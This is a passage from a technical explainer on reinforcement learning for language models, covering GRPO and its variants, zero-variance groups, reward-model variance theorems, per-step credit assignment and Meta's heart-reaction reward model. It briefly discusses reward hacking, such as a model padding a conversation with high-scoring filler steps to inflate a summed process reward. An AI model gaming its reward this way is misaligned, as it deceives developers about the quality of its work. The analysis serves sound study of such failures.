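The division therefore changes the training objective from the success rate $p$, averaged over prompts, to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ when groups are large. Bay and Yearick take this result from earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$, about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, and about 32 at 0.1%. A small gain on a prompt that the model solves 0.1% of the time therefore counts for about 16 times as much as the same gain on one it solves half the time.

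Dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of a wrong answer as the answer gets longer. Suppose two of the wrong attempts are 100 and 1,000 tokens long. Both have an advantage of −0.38, but each token gets −0.0038 in the short one and −0.00038 in the long one. The REINFORCE estimator does not divide by length.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes both divisions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it when answers keep getting longer without getting more accurate, or when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because an evenly split group gets the largest weight under either rule. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which used groups of eight and realistic problem difficulties, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total gradient with the division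 and 14.3% without it.

The extra weight can also be useful. In the simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-weight policy instead of a shared language model, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. If both used the same learning rate, some of this gap comes from Dr. GRPO's smaller steps. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping $\sigma$ shrinks the advantages nearly threefold in a group of eight, while dropping the division by length makes the loss about 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. A developer who switches therefore has to choose a new learning rate before comparing the two.

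### Groups in which every answer earns the same

If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight succeed. The probability of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G .$$

At $p = 0.001$ and $G = 8$, this is 99.2%, practically all of it from groups without a single success.

| Chance of success | Groups of 8 with equal rewards | Groups of 64 with equal rewards | Answers generated per mixed group of 8 |
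|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | about 0% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 52.6% | 104 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 93.8% | 1,004 |

Larger groups don't reduce the number of answers needed to find a rare success. At $p = 0.001$, getting a mixed group of 64 takes about 1,030 answers on average, slightly more than getting a mixed group of eight. Plain REINFORCE has the same problem, and comparing answers doesn't solve it, because grouping answers doesn't change how many of them succeed.

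Equal rewards within a group are common even in mathematics. Bay and Yearick used published data in which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted each of 215,608 problems 64 times. Rewards would be equal in 44% of groups of eight answers and still in 17% of groups of 64. The model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, counted only prompts on which every answer failed. For a 7-billion-parameter model on a difficult problem set, these made up 79.2% of prompts before training and 77.5% after one pass through the data. They warn that such prompts can do harm, because the KL penalty still pulls the model towards its starting policy and, with no reward to oppose it, the model may lose what it has learned.

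### Resampling and larger groups

*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards groups of answers that all received the same reward. It keeps drawing prompts and generating answers until the batch is full of groups with both successes and failures. Ignoring the KL penalty, the discarded groups would have added zero to the update, so removing them doesn't change its average direction. It does make each update less noisy, because more of the batch contributes.

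Resampling requires more generation, about 3.5 times as much in Bay and Yearick's simulation. At $p = 0.001$ it would be about 125 times as much. *DAPO* argues that resampling often adds less time than the extra generation suggests, because the longest answers determine how long each step takes when a system waits for every answer to finish. In its experiments, training reached the same performance sooner with resampling than without.

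Later comparisons are less favourable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that resampling required more computation and limited accuracy after about step 75. It attributes the limited accuracy to the filter, which it says can remove the correct answers from a group and leave the wrong ones. But DAPO's rule discards whole groups, so the cause remains unclear. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DAPO scored 40.2% on a standard set of 500 maths problems, compared with 39.8% for ordinary GRPO.

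*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) objects that the advantages in the surviving groups are statistically biased. At $p = 0.001$, a surviving group of eight almost always has exactly one success. RLOO then gives each failure an advantage of −0.14, although the true advantage is −0.001. But a failed answer is in a surviving group only about 0.7% of the time and otherwise gets zero, so its average advantage over all groups is −0.001, the true value. The bias is a problem for anyone who uses a single surviving group to estimate how hard the prompt is, but it does not make RLOO's average gradient wrong.

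A more practical objection is that a fixed group size leaves out the hardest prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that these prompts almost always produce groups with equal rewards, so DAPO's filter concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty. It instead generates more answers for harder prompts. Bay and Yearick estimate that GRPO needs 11 answers at a 50% success rate, and 69 at 5%, to get 95% of the gradient that a very large group would give. At a 0.1% success rate, a developer would need about 693 answers for a 50% chance of seeing at least one success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) enlarges the advantages of correct answers on hard prompts, which works only if the group contains a correct answer.

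### Learning from groups that all failed

Learning from a group in which every answer failed requires some other information. One option, which Bay and Yearick mention, is to compare each reward with a fixed constant instead of the group mean. This makes every failed answer less likely, but the group still provides no information about which answers should become more likely.

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, it uses a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. Each step's value is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that answer. The method then subtracts the average value over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation, so different steps of the same answer can get different advantages.

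The reported improvement over GRPO for the 7-billion-parameter model is about 12%, averaged over the relative gains on six tests. Most of it comes from the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, a 50% relative gain from solving one more of the 30 problems. The average score across the six tests rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 42.0% to 43.6%.

The fallback also depends on the step scorer where it is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores matched the correctness of the final answer reasonably well on a standard problem set but much less well on harder sets, which produce most of the groups with no correct answers. Switching between the two signals limits the effect of this weakness. The smaller model solved 31% of a set of school maths problems when trained on step scores alone, combined into one reward per answer, compared with 71% after ordinary GRPO.

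### Reward models that barely separate the answers

Exact ties are rare because a reward model gives scores such as 0.52 and 0.66, but near-ties cause a similar problem. Suppose a second reward model gave the four versions of the tenant's letter 0.55, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.57, instead of 0.31, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.66. Both models rank the letters in the same order, and a best-of-four search would pick the same one. But RLOO would learn much more slowly from the second model's scores, because they produce smaller advantages.

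Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem. They define the reward variance for a prompt as the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers. (This is a different quantity from the variance of the gradient estimate.) In the example it falls from about 0.027 to 0.000125. Training maximises the average score minus a KL penalty, and $t_\gamma$ is the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. They prove that

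$$t_\gamma \ \ge\ \frac{c}{L^2J^2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model and $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the starting policy. $L$ is the maximum answer length, $J$ measures how strongly the model's token scores respond to changes in its weights during training, and $c$ depends on $\gamma$ and the strength of the KL penalty. Low variance makes the objective nearly flat around the starting policy, and the proof shows that it also keeps the slope from increasing quickly. If the variance fell on every prompt as much as in the letter example, the minimum time would be about six times as long. The bound holds for both the reward model's score and the true reward the developer cares about.

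The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It applies to any language model that turns token scores into probabilities with a softmax, but the bound weakens if $J$ grows during training. Low variance guarantees slow progress, but the theorem doesn't imply that high variance makes progress fast.

A second theorem concerns accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes training fast. The accurate model gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate one gives a very high score to a single excellent answer and misranks the rest. The proof needs stronger assumptions: a separate adjustable weight for every possible answer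 and a KL penalty that is not too large. It shows that such reward models exist, but not how common they are.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong reward model's scores as the true reward in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.111. The other five had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. When trained with RLOO, the policy improved much more slowly with the sixth model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, though across only a handful of reward models.

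In the first two passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward under such models levelled off sooner and could decline through reward hacking. A second experiment, with public reward models, showed that high variance alone was not enough either. Training on the model with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much.

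A developer could multiply all the scores by a constant to increase the variance, but this also multiplies the noise, and in preliminary tests it didn't change the pattern. GRPO's division by $\sigma$ rescales the scores separately for each prompt and would largely undo the compression in the letter example. The theorem does not cover that case, because GRPO no longer follows the gradient of the average score. Developers can also select prompts on which the scores differ more, as Meta does for its chatbot characters.

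### Several scored answers to one context

Group comparison needs several scored answers to exactly the same context. Maths answers can be scored automatically, but a live user rates only one answer. A reward model can score a whole group, but the advantages then depend on its scores, including those that misjudge what the user wants.

Conversations also diverge after the model's first answer. If the model answers the tenant's opening message eight times, one answer may ask which country she lives in while another goes straight to a draft, and she would reply differently to each. The eight conversations would then share only her opening message. To compare eight versions of the fourth message, a company has to generate them all from the same first three messages, which it can take from its log.

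## Dividing credit among tokens, steps and turns

RLOO and GRPO compare several answers to the same prompt to see which did better, but they give every token of an answer the same advantage. Other methods split the reward among the messages. Most of them come from work on mathematics or on tasks that a developer can rerun, so suppose for now that the tenant is a simulated user, a program that the developer can save at any point and restart from there. The model sends its four messages (a clarifying question, an explanation, an aggressive draft and a calmer draft) and the reward is 1.

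### Restarting from each message

Equal credit needs only the final reward and a baseline. If conversations that start with this request earn a thumbs-up 20% of the time, each of the four messages gets 1 − 0.20 = +0.80. The aggressive draft therefore gets as much credit as the calmer one.

VinePPO, which Zhang describes as PPO with measured values in place of a learned critic, generates $K$ continuations from a point $h_t$ in the output and averages their rewards:

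$$V(h_t) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}.$$

Suppose the developer restarts the conversation 100 times just before each message, and the thumbs-up follows in 20, 30, 35 and 15 cases. These measured success rates match the values the critic predicted earlier. Zhang calculates a message's credit as the final reward minus the success rate before the message, which still gives the aggressive draft +0.65. Subtracting the success rate before each message from the rate after it gives +0.10, +0.05, −0.20 and +0.85, the same as the temporal-difference errors.

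The small credits are hard to measure. With 100 continuations from each point, the standard error is about 0.06 for the question's credit of +0.10 and 0.07 for the explanation's +0.05. Reducing the explanation's standard error to 0.01 would take about 4,400 continuations from each of two points. The question's credit also includes luck in the tenant's reply, because the second measurement starts after she has answered. To remove that luck, the developer has to restart the conversation after the question but before the reply, and average over many replies.

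Assigning credit to individual tokens requires many more continuations. Ten from each of the 600 tokens would mean generating 6,000 conversations to assign credit in one. Some methods restart only at selected points, such as the boundaries between segments of an argument. VinePPO improved on its own PPO baselines on two sets of maths problems, according to Zhang, but continuing a maths solution needs only computing time. Each continuation takes more work when it also has to rerun web searches or code. AgentPRM, a method for such tasks, therefore trains a critic on temporal-difference errors and reports eight times better sample efficiency than labelling steps with continuations.

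### Scoring steps with a learned model

A process reward model moves the work to an earlier stage. The developer collects labeled steps, trains a model to predict the labels, and uses it to score new steps without restarting generation. People can label the steps, but this is slow and expensive. Math-Shepherd, an automatic alternative that Zhang describes, samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

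A right answer does not prove that the step was right, because a model can recover from an error or reach the answer by a faulty route. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this weakness with a comparison on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can name the first wrong step of a maths solution or recognise that there is none. A 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on human step labels had an F1 score of 56.5 out of 100, while a version trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9.

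A clarifying question is harder to label than a line of algebra. Anyone who knows algebra can check whether an equation follows from the one before, but the value of asking a user for clarification is subjective and depends on the context, according to Zhang. A scorer may learn that questions about the user's country are usually sensible without learning to check whether a particular user has already given the answer in her request.

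### Why adding up step scores invites reward hacking

The developer also has to combine the scores. According to Zhang, standard process reward models value a step by the expected sum of its own score and all later ones. Suppose a process reward model scores the tenant's conversation like this:

| Message | Score | Sum from here on | Minimum from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
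| Explanation | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Aggressive draft | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Calmer draft | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The model can raise the sum without improving the letter. If it adds a message that politely restates the tenant's request, and the scorer gives this 0.9, the total goes from 2.6 to 3.5. Cheng and colleagues proposed a different rule in *Stop Summation* (2025). As Zhang summarises their argument, summing lets a model hide errors behind safe, high-scoring steps that contribute nothing to the answer. Their method, PURE, values a point by the lowest score still to come:

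$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}\Big].$$

The restated request leaves the minimum at 0.3, and no added step can ever raise it.

The minimum suits a proof, because one invalid step ruins it. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, illustrates the same objection to sums with numbers. If each of 100 steps is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then 99 are correct on average, but the chance that all 100 are correct is 37%. In Emadi's test on 50 solutions to school maths problems, 16% had mostly correct steps and a wrong final answer. Training directly on the probability that every step is correct can shrink the gradient. At 95% accuracy per step, the gradient for a 100-step solution is about 0.6% of what it would be if the other 99 steps didn't also have to be correct. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards this probability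 as the model improves.

A conversation can recover from a bad step, but the minimum doesn't reflect the recovery. The tenant was happy in the end, yet the question and the explanation are still valued at 0.3 because of the draft that followed them. One wrong score can also set the value of every step before it. Removing a step never lowers the minimum, so a model could learn to skip clarifying questions if the scorer tends to underrate them.

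Another remedy is to change what each score measures. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two kinds of step reward that developers derive from continuations. One is the success rate after a step, and the other is the advantage, which is the change in success rate that the step causes. They prove that using the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards doesn't change which policy is best, whereas using success rates can.

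In a conversation with two model messages, rewarding each message with the success rate that follows it can favor the worse opening. Suppose that after opening A, the current model gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, whatever it writes next. After opening B, it gets one only 10% of the time, because it rarely writes the one letter that would always succeed. The best plan is B followed by that letter. Adding up success rates gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for B, so training would choose A and succeed 60% of the time instead of always. If the initial success rate is $V_0$, adding up the changes in success rate gives $0.6 - V_0$ for A and $(0.1 - V_0) + (1.0 - 0.1) = 1 - V_0$ for B, which correctly ranks B higher. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which using success rates lowers the reward by at least a third of the reward scale.

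Scoring each message by how much it changes the success rate also removes the gain from padding. A message that restates the request and leaves the chance of a thumbs-up at 35% would add 0.35 to a sum of success rates but nothing to a sum of changes. This holds when the success rates are accurate, but a learned scorer can still overrate the padding.

### Assigning credit after the conversation ends

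Some methods use only finished conversations. RUDDER, a method from 2019, trains a model to predict the final reward from each partial trajectory. In Zhang's notation, a step's credit is the change in the prediction:

$$c_t = \hat R(s_{0:t}) - \hat R(s_{0:t-1}).$$

The calculation resembles the temporal-difference error and requires only training the predictor and running it on each conversation. If the predictor gives 0.20 at the start, 0.22 after the clarifying question, 0.35 after the explanation, 0.15 after the rejected draft and 0.95 after the calmer one, the credits are +0.02, +0.13, −0.20 and +0.80. Even a predictor that forecasts the final reward well can divide it badly. In this example, the prediction didn't reflect the question's value until the explanation cited the right deadline, so the explanation received most of the credit due to the question.

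Some variants save compute by reusing an existing model. RED fits a linear regression to a reward model's internal activations to estimate each token's contribution. ITPO derives rewards for turns from changes in the policy's log-probabilities, and was tested on tutoring and recommendation conversations.

Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome. For a single choice, it amounts to Bayes' rule:

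$$P(\text{reward}\mid \text{question}) = P(\text{reward})\,\frac{P(\text{question}\mid\text{reward})}{P(\text{question})}.$$

If the model asks the clarifying question in half of all conversations, and in three quarters of those that earn a thumbs-up, the success rate after asking is 0.20 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.30. The question's credit is again +0.10. Situations later in a conversation rarely repeat, so a trained model has to estimate how likely each message was given the outcome, and errors in those estimates cause errors in the credit.

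Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened with a different message. In C3, a language model acting as a critic simulates the conversation with one turn replaced by a default and predicts the reward. The turn's credit is the actual reward minus this prediction. For example, if the assistant asks for the tenant's country and the actual reward is 1, the question gets +0.6 when the default is to guess the country, with a predicted reward of 0.4. It gets +0.95 when the default is a refusal, with a predicted reward of 0.05. The method requires a few generated texts per turn and no further contact with the user. Zhang warns that the result reflects the critic's expectations, and that knowing the outcome does not by itself distinguish a useful message from a lucky one. SWEET-RL, from Meta, gives its critic additional information during training, such as the correct answer, but a letter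 to a landlord has no single correct answer.

Replacing one message at a time also fails when two messages could do the same job. Suppose the model asks for the country in its first message but would otherwise have asked in its second. Removing either chance to ask changes nothing, so both get zero credit, although the letter needs one of them. SCAR, a method for reasoning steps, uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Each chance then gets half the credit. Calculating these values exactly for $n$ steps requires evaluating $2^n$ combinations, which is 16 for four messages and more than $10^{19}$ for a 64-turn agent run, so SCAR estimates them from samples.

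### How much a final reward can reveal

All these methods try to recover information about steps from a single final number, and theorists have reached conflicting answers about how much data this takes. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of logged trajectories, learning from final rewards needs no more data than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the logged totals:

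$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau,R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2 .$$

With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the error in the estimated value of a new policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm{log}}_h(s,a)} .$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage by comparing how often the new policy takes an action in a given state with how often the policy that produced the log did.

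The result holds because trajectories share intermediate states. Suppose two openings lead to the same state, two endings follow from it, and the log contains total rewards for all four combinations. Comparing the totals for the two openings with the same ending shows how much better one opening is. Errors in the fitted step rewards can cancel in all four totals only if they are equal for both openings and equal for both endings, in which case they don't change how the openings or the endings compare.

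Language models rarely satisfy this condition. Suppose each step offers two actions, the logged policy chose each half the time, and the new policy always chooses the same one. If states don't record earlier choices, $C$ is 2 at any trajectory length. But a language model's state is normally all the text so far, which includes every earlier choice, so $C$ is $2^H$ for a trajectory of $H$ steps. At 20 steps, that is more than a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the token level, state coverage reduces to coverage of whole trajectories.

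Emadi reaches a pessimistic conclusion about long processes. The model groups texts into abstract states, such as "on track" and "off track", and assumes that each step blurs the difference between them. At most a share $\eta < 1$ of the information that separates two hypotheses about an early step survives each later step. Telling the hypotheses apart from final outcomes with a total error of at most $\epsilon$ therefore takes at least

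$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

trajectories as long as $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2 \le 1$, where $\Delta^2$ measures how different the states are immediately after step $t$.

If every later step has a 5% chance of switching between on track and off track, $\eta$ is $(1 - 2\times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$. After the three messages that follow the clarifying question, 53% of the information may remain, so learning about the question is quite feasible in a short chat. In a 64-turn agent run, less than two millionths of what the first turn contributed remains. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, learning about that turn would take about 4.7 million outcomes, and doubling the data would make it possible to learn about turns only about three turns further back.

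Repeated attempts at the same problem reveal less about problems in general than the same number of independent attempts. In Emadi's test on school maths problems, the outcomes of repeated attempts had a correlation of about 0.49, so even unlimited attempts from one starting point gave about as much information as two independent ones. A developer can still measure the success rate at one fixed point as precisely as the budget allows, provided that the continuations are sampled independently.

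Emadi attributes the difference between the two results to their assumptions about coverage. Jia and colleagues require $C$ to stay bounded, whereas Emadi considers processes in which $C$ grows exponentially with length. But coverage can't be the whole explanation. One of Emadi's conditions for blurring is that every abstract state can follow every other with at least some minimum probability, and a log of such a process covers all the abstract states. The lower bound also applies only to tests that see just the final outcomes, so it doesn't rule out a critic that reads the intermediate states and learns how one leads to the next.

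A model that gathers its own data can also need far more of it when it learns only from final rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from final rewards when a manageable range of data can cover everything the candidate policies might do. They also construct problems in which the reward depends on $d$ features and the number of episodes needed with final rewards alone grows exponentially in $d$. With step rewards, known algorithms come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. These problems have only two steps, so a long horizon is not the only source of the gap.

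Chen and colleagues also show that a common shortcut, fitting a reward model and then using it to decide what to explore, can fail. The learner may keep returning to situations that never expose the reward model's errors, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough.

### Learning to find errors from final verdicts

None of these theorems accounts for what a language model has already learned. A model that has learned algebra can often detect a wrong step before it gets any feedback that the answer is wrong. Fan and colleagues tested whether rewarding only the final verdict could strengthen this ability. Their model takes a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the entire response, including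 the unchecked step labels.

After training on about 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.7. A version of that model built for longer reasoning went from 60.3 to 85.2. During the first pass through the data, the first model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 0.7 when it had to output labels directly.

Fan and colleagues explain the effect with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels and $D$ the true verdict, and let $E$ be what the model has worked out before it starts writing. If the model's verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

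$$I(Z;Y\mid E) \ \ge\ H(D\mid E) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,E).$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the steps. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the verdict, minus the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate and the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if all the step labels were known. If the verdict is initially a coin flip, the model is wrong 10% of the time, and the steps fully determine the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. This is a weak guarantee, since identifying the first error in a ten-step solution, or recognising that there is none, can take up to 3.5 bits. The inequality explains why the reasoning must contain some information about the steps, but it doesn't explain the size of the improvement.

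Gains were smaller and less consistent on agent tasks. Three models were tested on finding the first error in tool-using conversations, and their average accuracies rose by 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the change ranged from +17.2 points on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, to −3.2 on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it never ran a necessary search, even though every step it took was valid, and the last term in the inequality is then large. A thumbs-up probably has the same problem, because a tenant may withhold one even when no message in the conversation was faulty.

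A model that gets better at judging whole solutions doesn't necessarily get better at labeling individual steps. One 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts on whole solutions improved quickly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it found a shortcut for predicting the verdict. They suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, a rule that requires no step labels.

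### When nobody can restart the user

With the simulated tenant, the developer can establish what the clarifying question caused. In symbols, Zhang's definition of credit is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R^{a} - R^{a'} \mid \text{same state before the message}\big],$$

where $R^{a}$ is the reward after the message $a$ and $R^{a'}$ the reward after an alternative. Zhang's first identification result is that the average difference between paired runs is an unbiased estimate of this quantity if the developer restores the same state before each run. The two runs must also share the later policy, the length of the conversation, the rule for the reward and the source of random variation. The state includes everything that affects what happens next. For the simulated tenant, this means her patience and her knowledge of the law as well as the text.

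Zhang also shows that a log of texts and rewards may not be enough to determine even the sign of the credit. This can happen when the model's choice depends on an uploaded file that the log omits. Formally, the model's action $A$ equals a hidden variable $Z$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the logged reward is always 1. Suppose $Z = 1$ means that the file lacks the tenant's address, so the model asks a question, and $Z = 0$ means that the file contains the address, so the model starts drafting. The table adds the reward that the other message would have earned, under two assumptions about tenants.

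| Hidden $Z$ | Logged message | Logged reward | Reward for the other message if questions help | Reward for the other message if questions annoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Draft | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If questions help, the question's effect is 1 − 0 = +1 when the address is missing and 1 − 1 = 0 when it isn't, an average of +½. If questions annoy users, the effects are 1 − 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = −1, an average of −½. Both cases produce the same log, and RUDDER would give the question no credit from it because the predicted reward never changes. The hindsight calculation would also give zero, because questions are exactly as common in rewarded conversations as in all conversations.

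The example works only if the hidden variable influences the model's choice. Zhang states that logs are sufficient when, within the recorded state, the choice of message is unrelated to how the user would have reacted to each option, and both options have some chance of occurring. A company can come close to meeting these conditions by logging everything the model receives. The model samples its message from probabilities that depend on its input, so a tenant's unspoken impatience can affect whether it asks a question only through what she writes. If the model in the example chose at random between question and draft, thumbs-ups would follow all the questions and half the drafts if questions help, or half the questions and all the drafts if they annoy.

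Choosing between the two messages at random therefore lets us estimate the average effect across users, but it can't show whether a particular tenant's thumbs-up depended on the question. For that, we would need to see her react to each message from the same starting point, which is impossible because reading one changes her starting point for the other.

Estimating even the average effect of a clarifying question takes many conversations when reactions are rare. Suppose 0.10% of conversations earn a heart without the question and 0.12% with it. A company would need about 220,000 conversations in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors. It would also have to count hearts anywhere in the conversation, since users often leave no reaction on the question itself. The company could run this experiment on a common opening request, but by the fourth message almost every history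 is unique, so it would have to pool different conversations and use a model to judge which are similar.

A simulated tenant or a process reward model avoids these drawbacks, but Zhang treats the credit they assign as a proxy until someone has checked it against real continuations or interventions. An experiment on opening questions could check how a simulated tenant reacts to them, but it would provide little evidence about how she reacts to a second draft.

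## Fitting a reward model to rare reactions

A reward model can score any number of answers to the same message, but it must first learn what users like from very rare reactions. Meta has published live tests of two such systems, one trained on heart reactions in its chat assistant and the other on clicks on Facebook adverts. A reward model can remove nearly all the randomness in individual reactions, but its mistakes carry over into the language model's training. In both systems, too much training produced text that scored higher but was worse.

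### A million conversations, a tenth of them with hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts after checking which first-day reactions correlated with users staying, defined as still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. People who like the assistant probably both tap hearts and come back, so these correlations don't show that earning more hearts would bring anyone back.

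The training set had one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Because hearts are so rare, the team raised their share from 0.1% to 10%. It then replaced the output layer of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, with one that gives a single probability $q(x)$, and minimised

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log q(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-q(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

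where $x_i$ is the conversation with its answer and $y_i$ is the label. The best prediction under this loss is the share of hearts among training examples like $x_i$.

The team tested the model on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. It gave an answer that had earned a heart a higher score than one that hadn't about 85% of the time. The team also scored ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between a version's average score and the change in how often users gave hearts in its live test was 0.95, though with only ten versions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta can use the score, alongside other checks, to stop a worse version before release. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a policy is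 trained to raise it.

The 85% is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model can judge answers. The two answers in each comparison come from different conversations, and a user who has just written "thank you" is more likely to tap a heart whatever the answer is. A model could get many of these comparisons right from the user's message alone, but in training it has to rank different answers to the same message.

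Han and colleagues tested whether separate labels can teach this, using a public dataset in which annotators chose between two answers to each prompt. They discarded one answer from each pair at random and labelled the other 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on full pairs. But because the choice was random, the prompt gave no clue to the label. The experiment therefore left out the main difficulty in Meta's traffic, where the prompt is a strong clue because hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

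### Correcting for the extra hearts

Raising the share of hearts changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose the company logs 100 million messages, keeps all 100,000 with hearts, and keeps a random 900,000 of the rest. It has then kept one in 111 of the messages without a heart. For any kind of answer with a true heart rate of $p$, the odds in the training set are therefore 111 times too high:

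$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 111\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad 111 = \frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999}.$$

Copying each heart 111 times would have the same effect on the odds. To recover the true rate from the model's prediction, the company can use

$$p = \frac{q}{q + 111\,(1-q)}.$$

| True heart rate | Prediction after upsampling |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.128% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 52.9% |
| 10% | 92.5% |

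Upsampling adds 4.7, the logarithm of 111, to every answer's log-odds. The differences between answers, and therefore their order, stay the same, so a best-of-four search picks the same answer with or without the correction.

Averaging the uncorrected probabilities can rank two versions of the assistant in the wrong order. If one version earns hearts at 0.4% on each of two prompts, its predictions average 30.8%. If another earns them at 0.02% on one prompt and 1% on the other, its true average is higher, at 0.51%, but its predictions average only 27.5%. Han and colleagues describe no correction. Their baseline assistant had a mean score of 2.2%, while about 0.1% of live messages earned a heart, which suggests that they averaged uncorrected scores. The correlation of 0.95 indicates that this did little harm when they compared versions. It would matter more if a company added the score to another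 reward or used it to forecast how many hearts a new version would earn.

### Why predicted rates are less noisy than reactions

Take two answers to the same request, one with a true heart rate of 0.128% and the other with 0.1%. The policy picks each half the time, and a single weight controls the choice, so the gradient of the log-probability, $g$, is +½ for the better answer and −½ for the other. If the reward $R$ is 1 for a heart and 0 otherwise, the expected gradient is

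$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 0.00128 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 0.001 = 0.00007.$$

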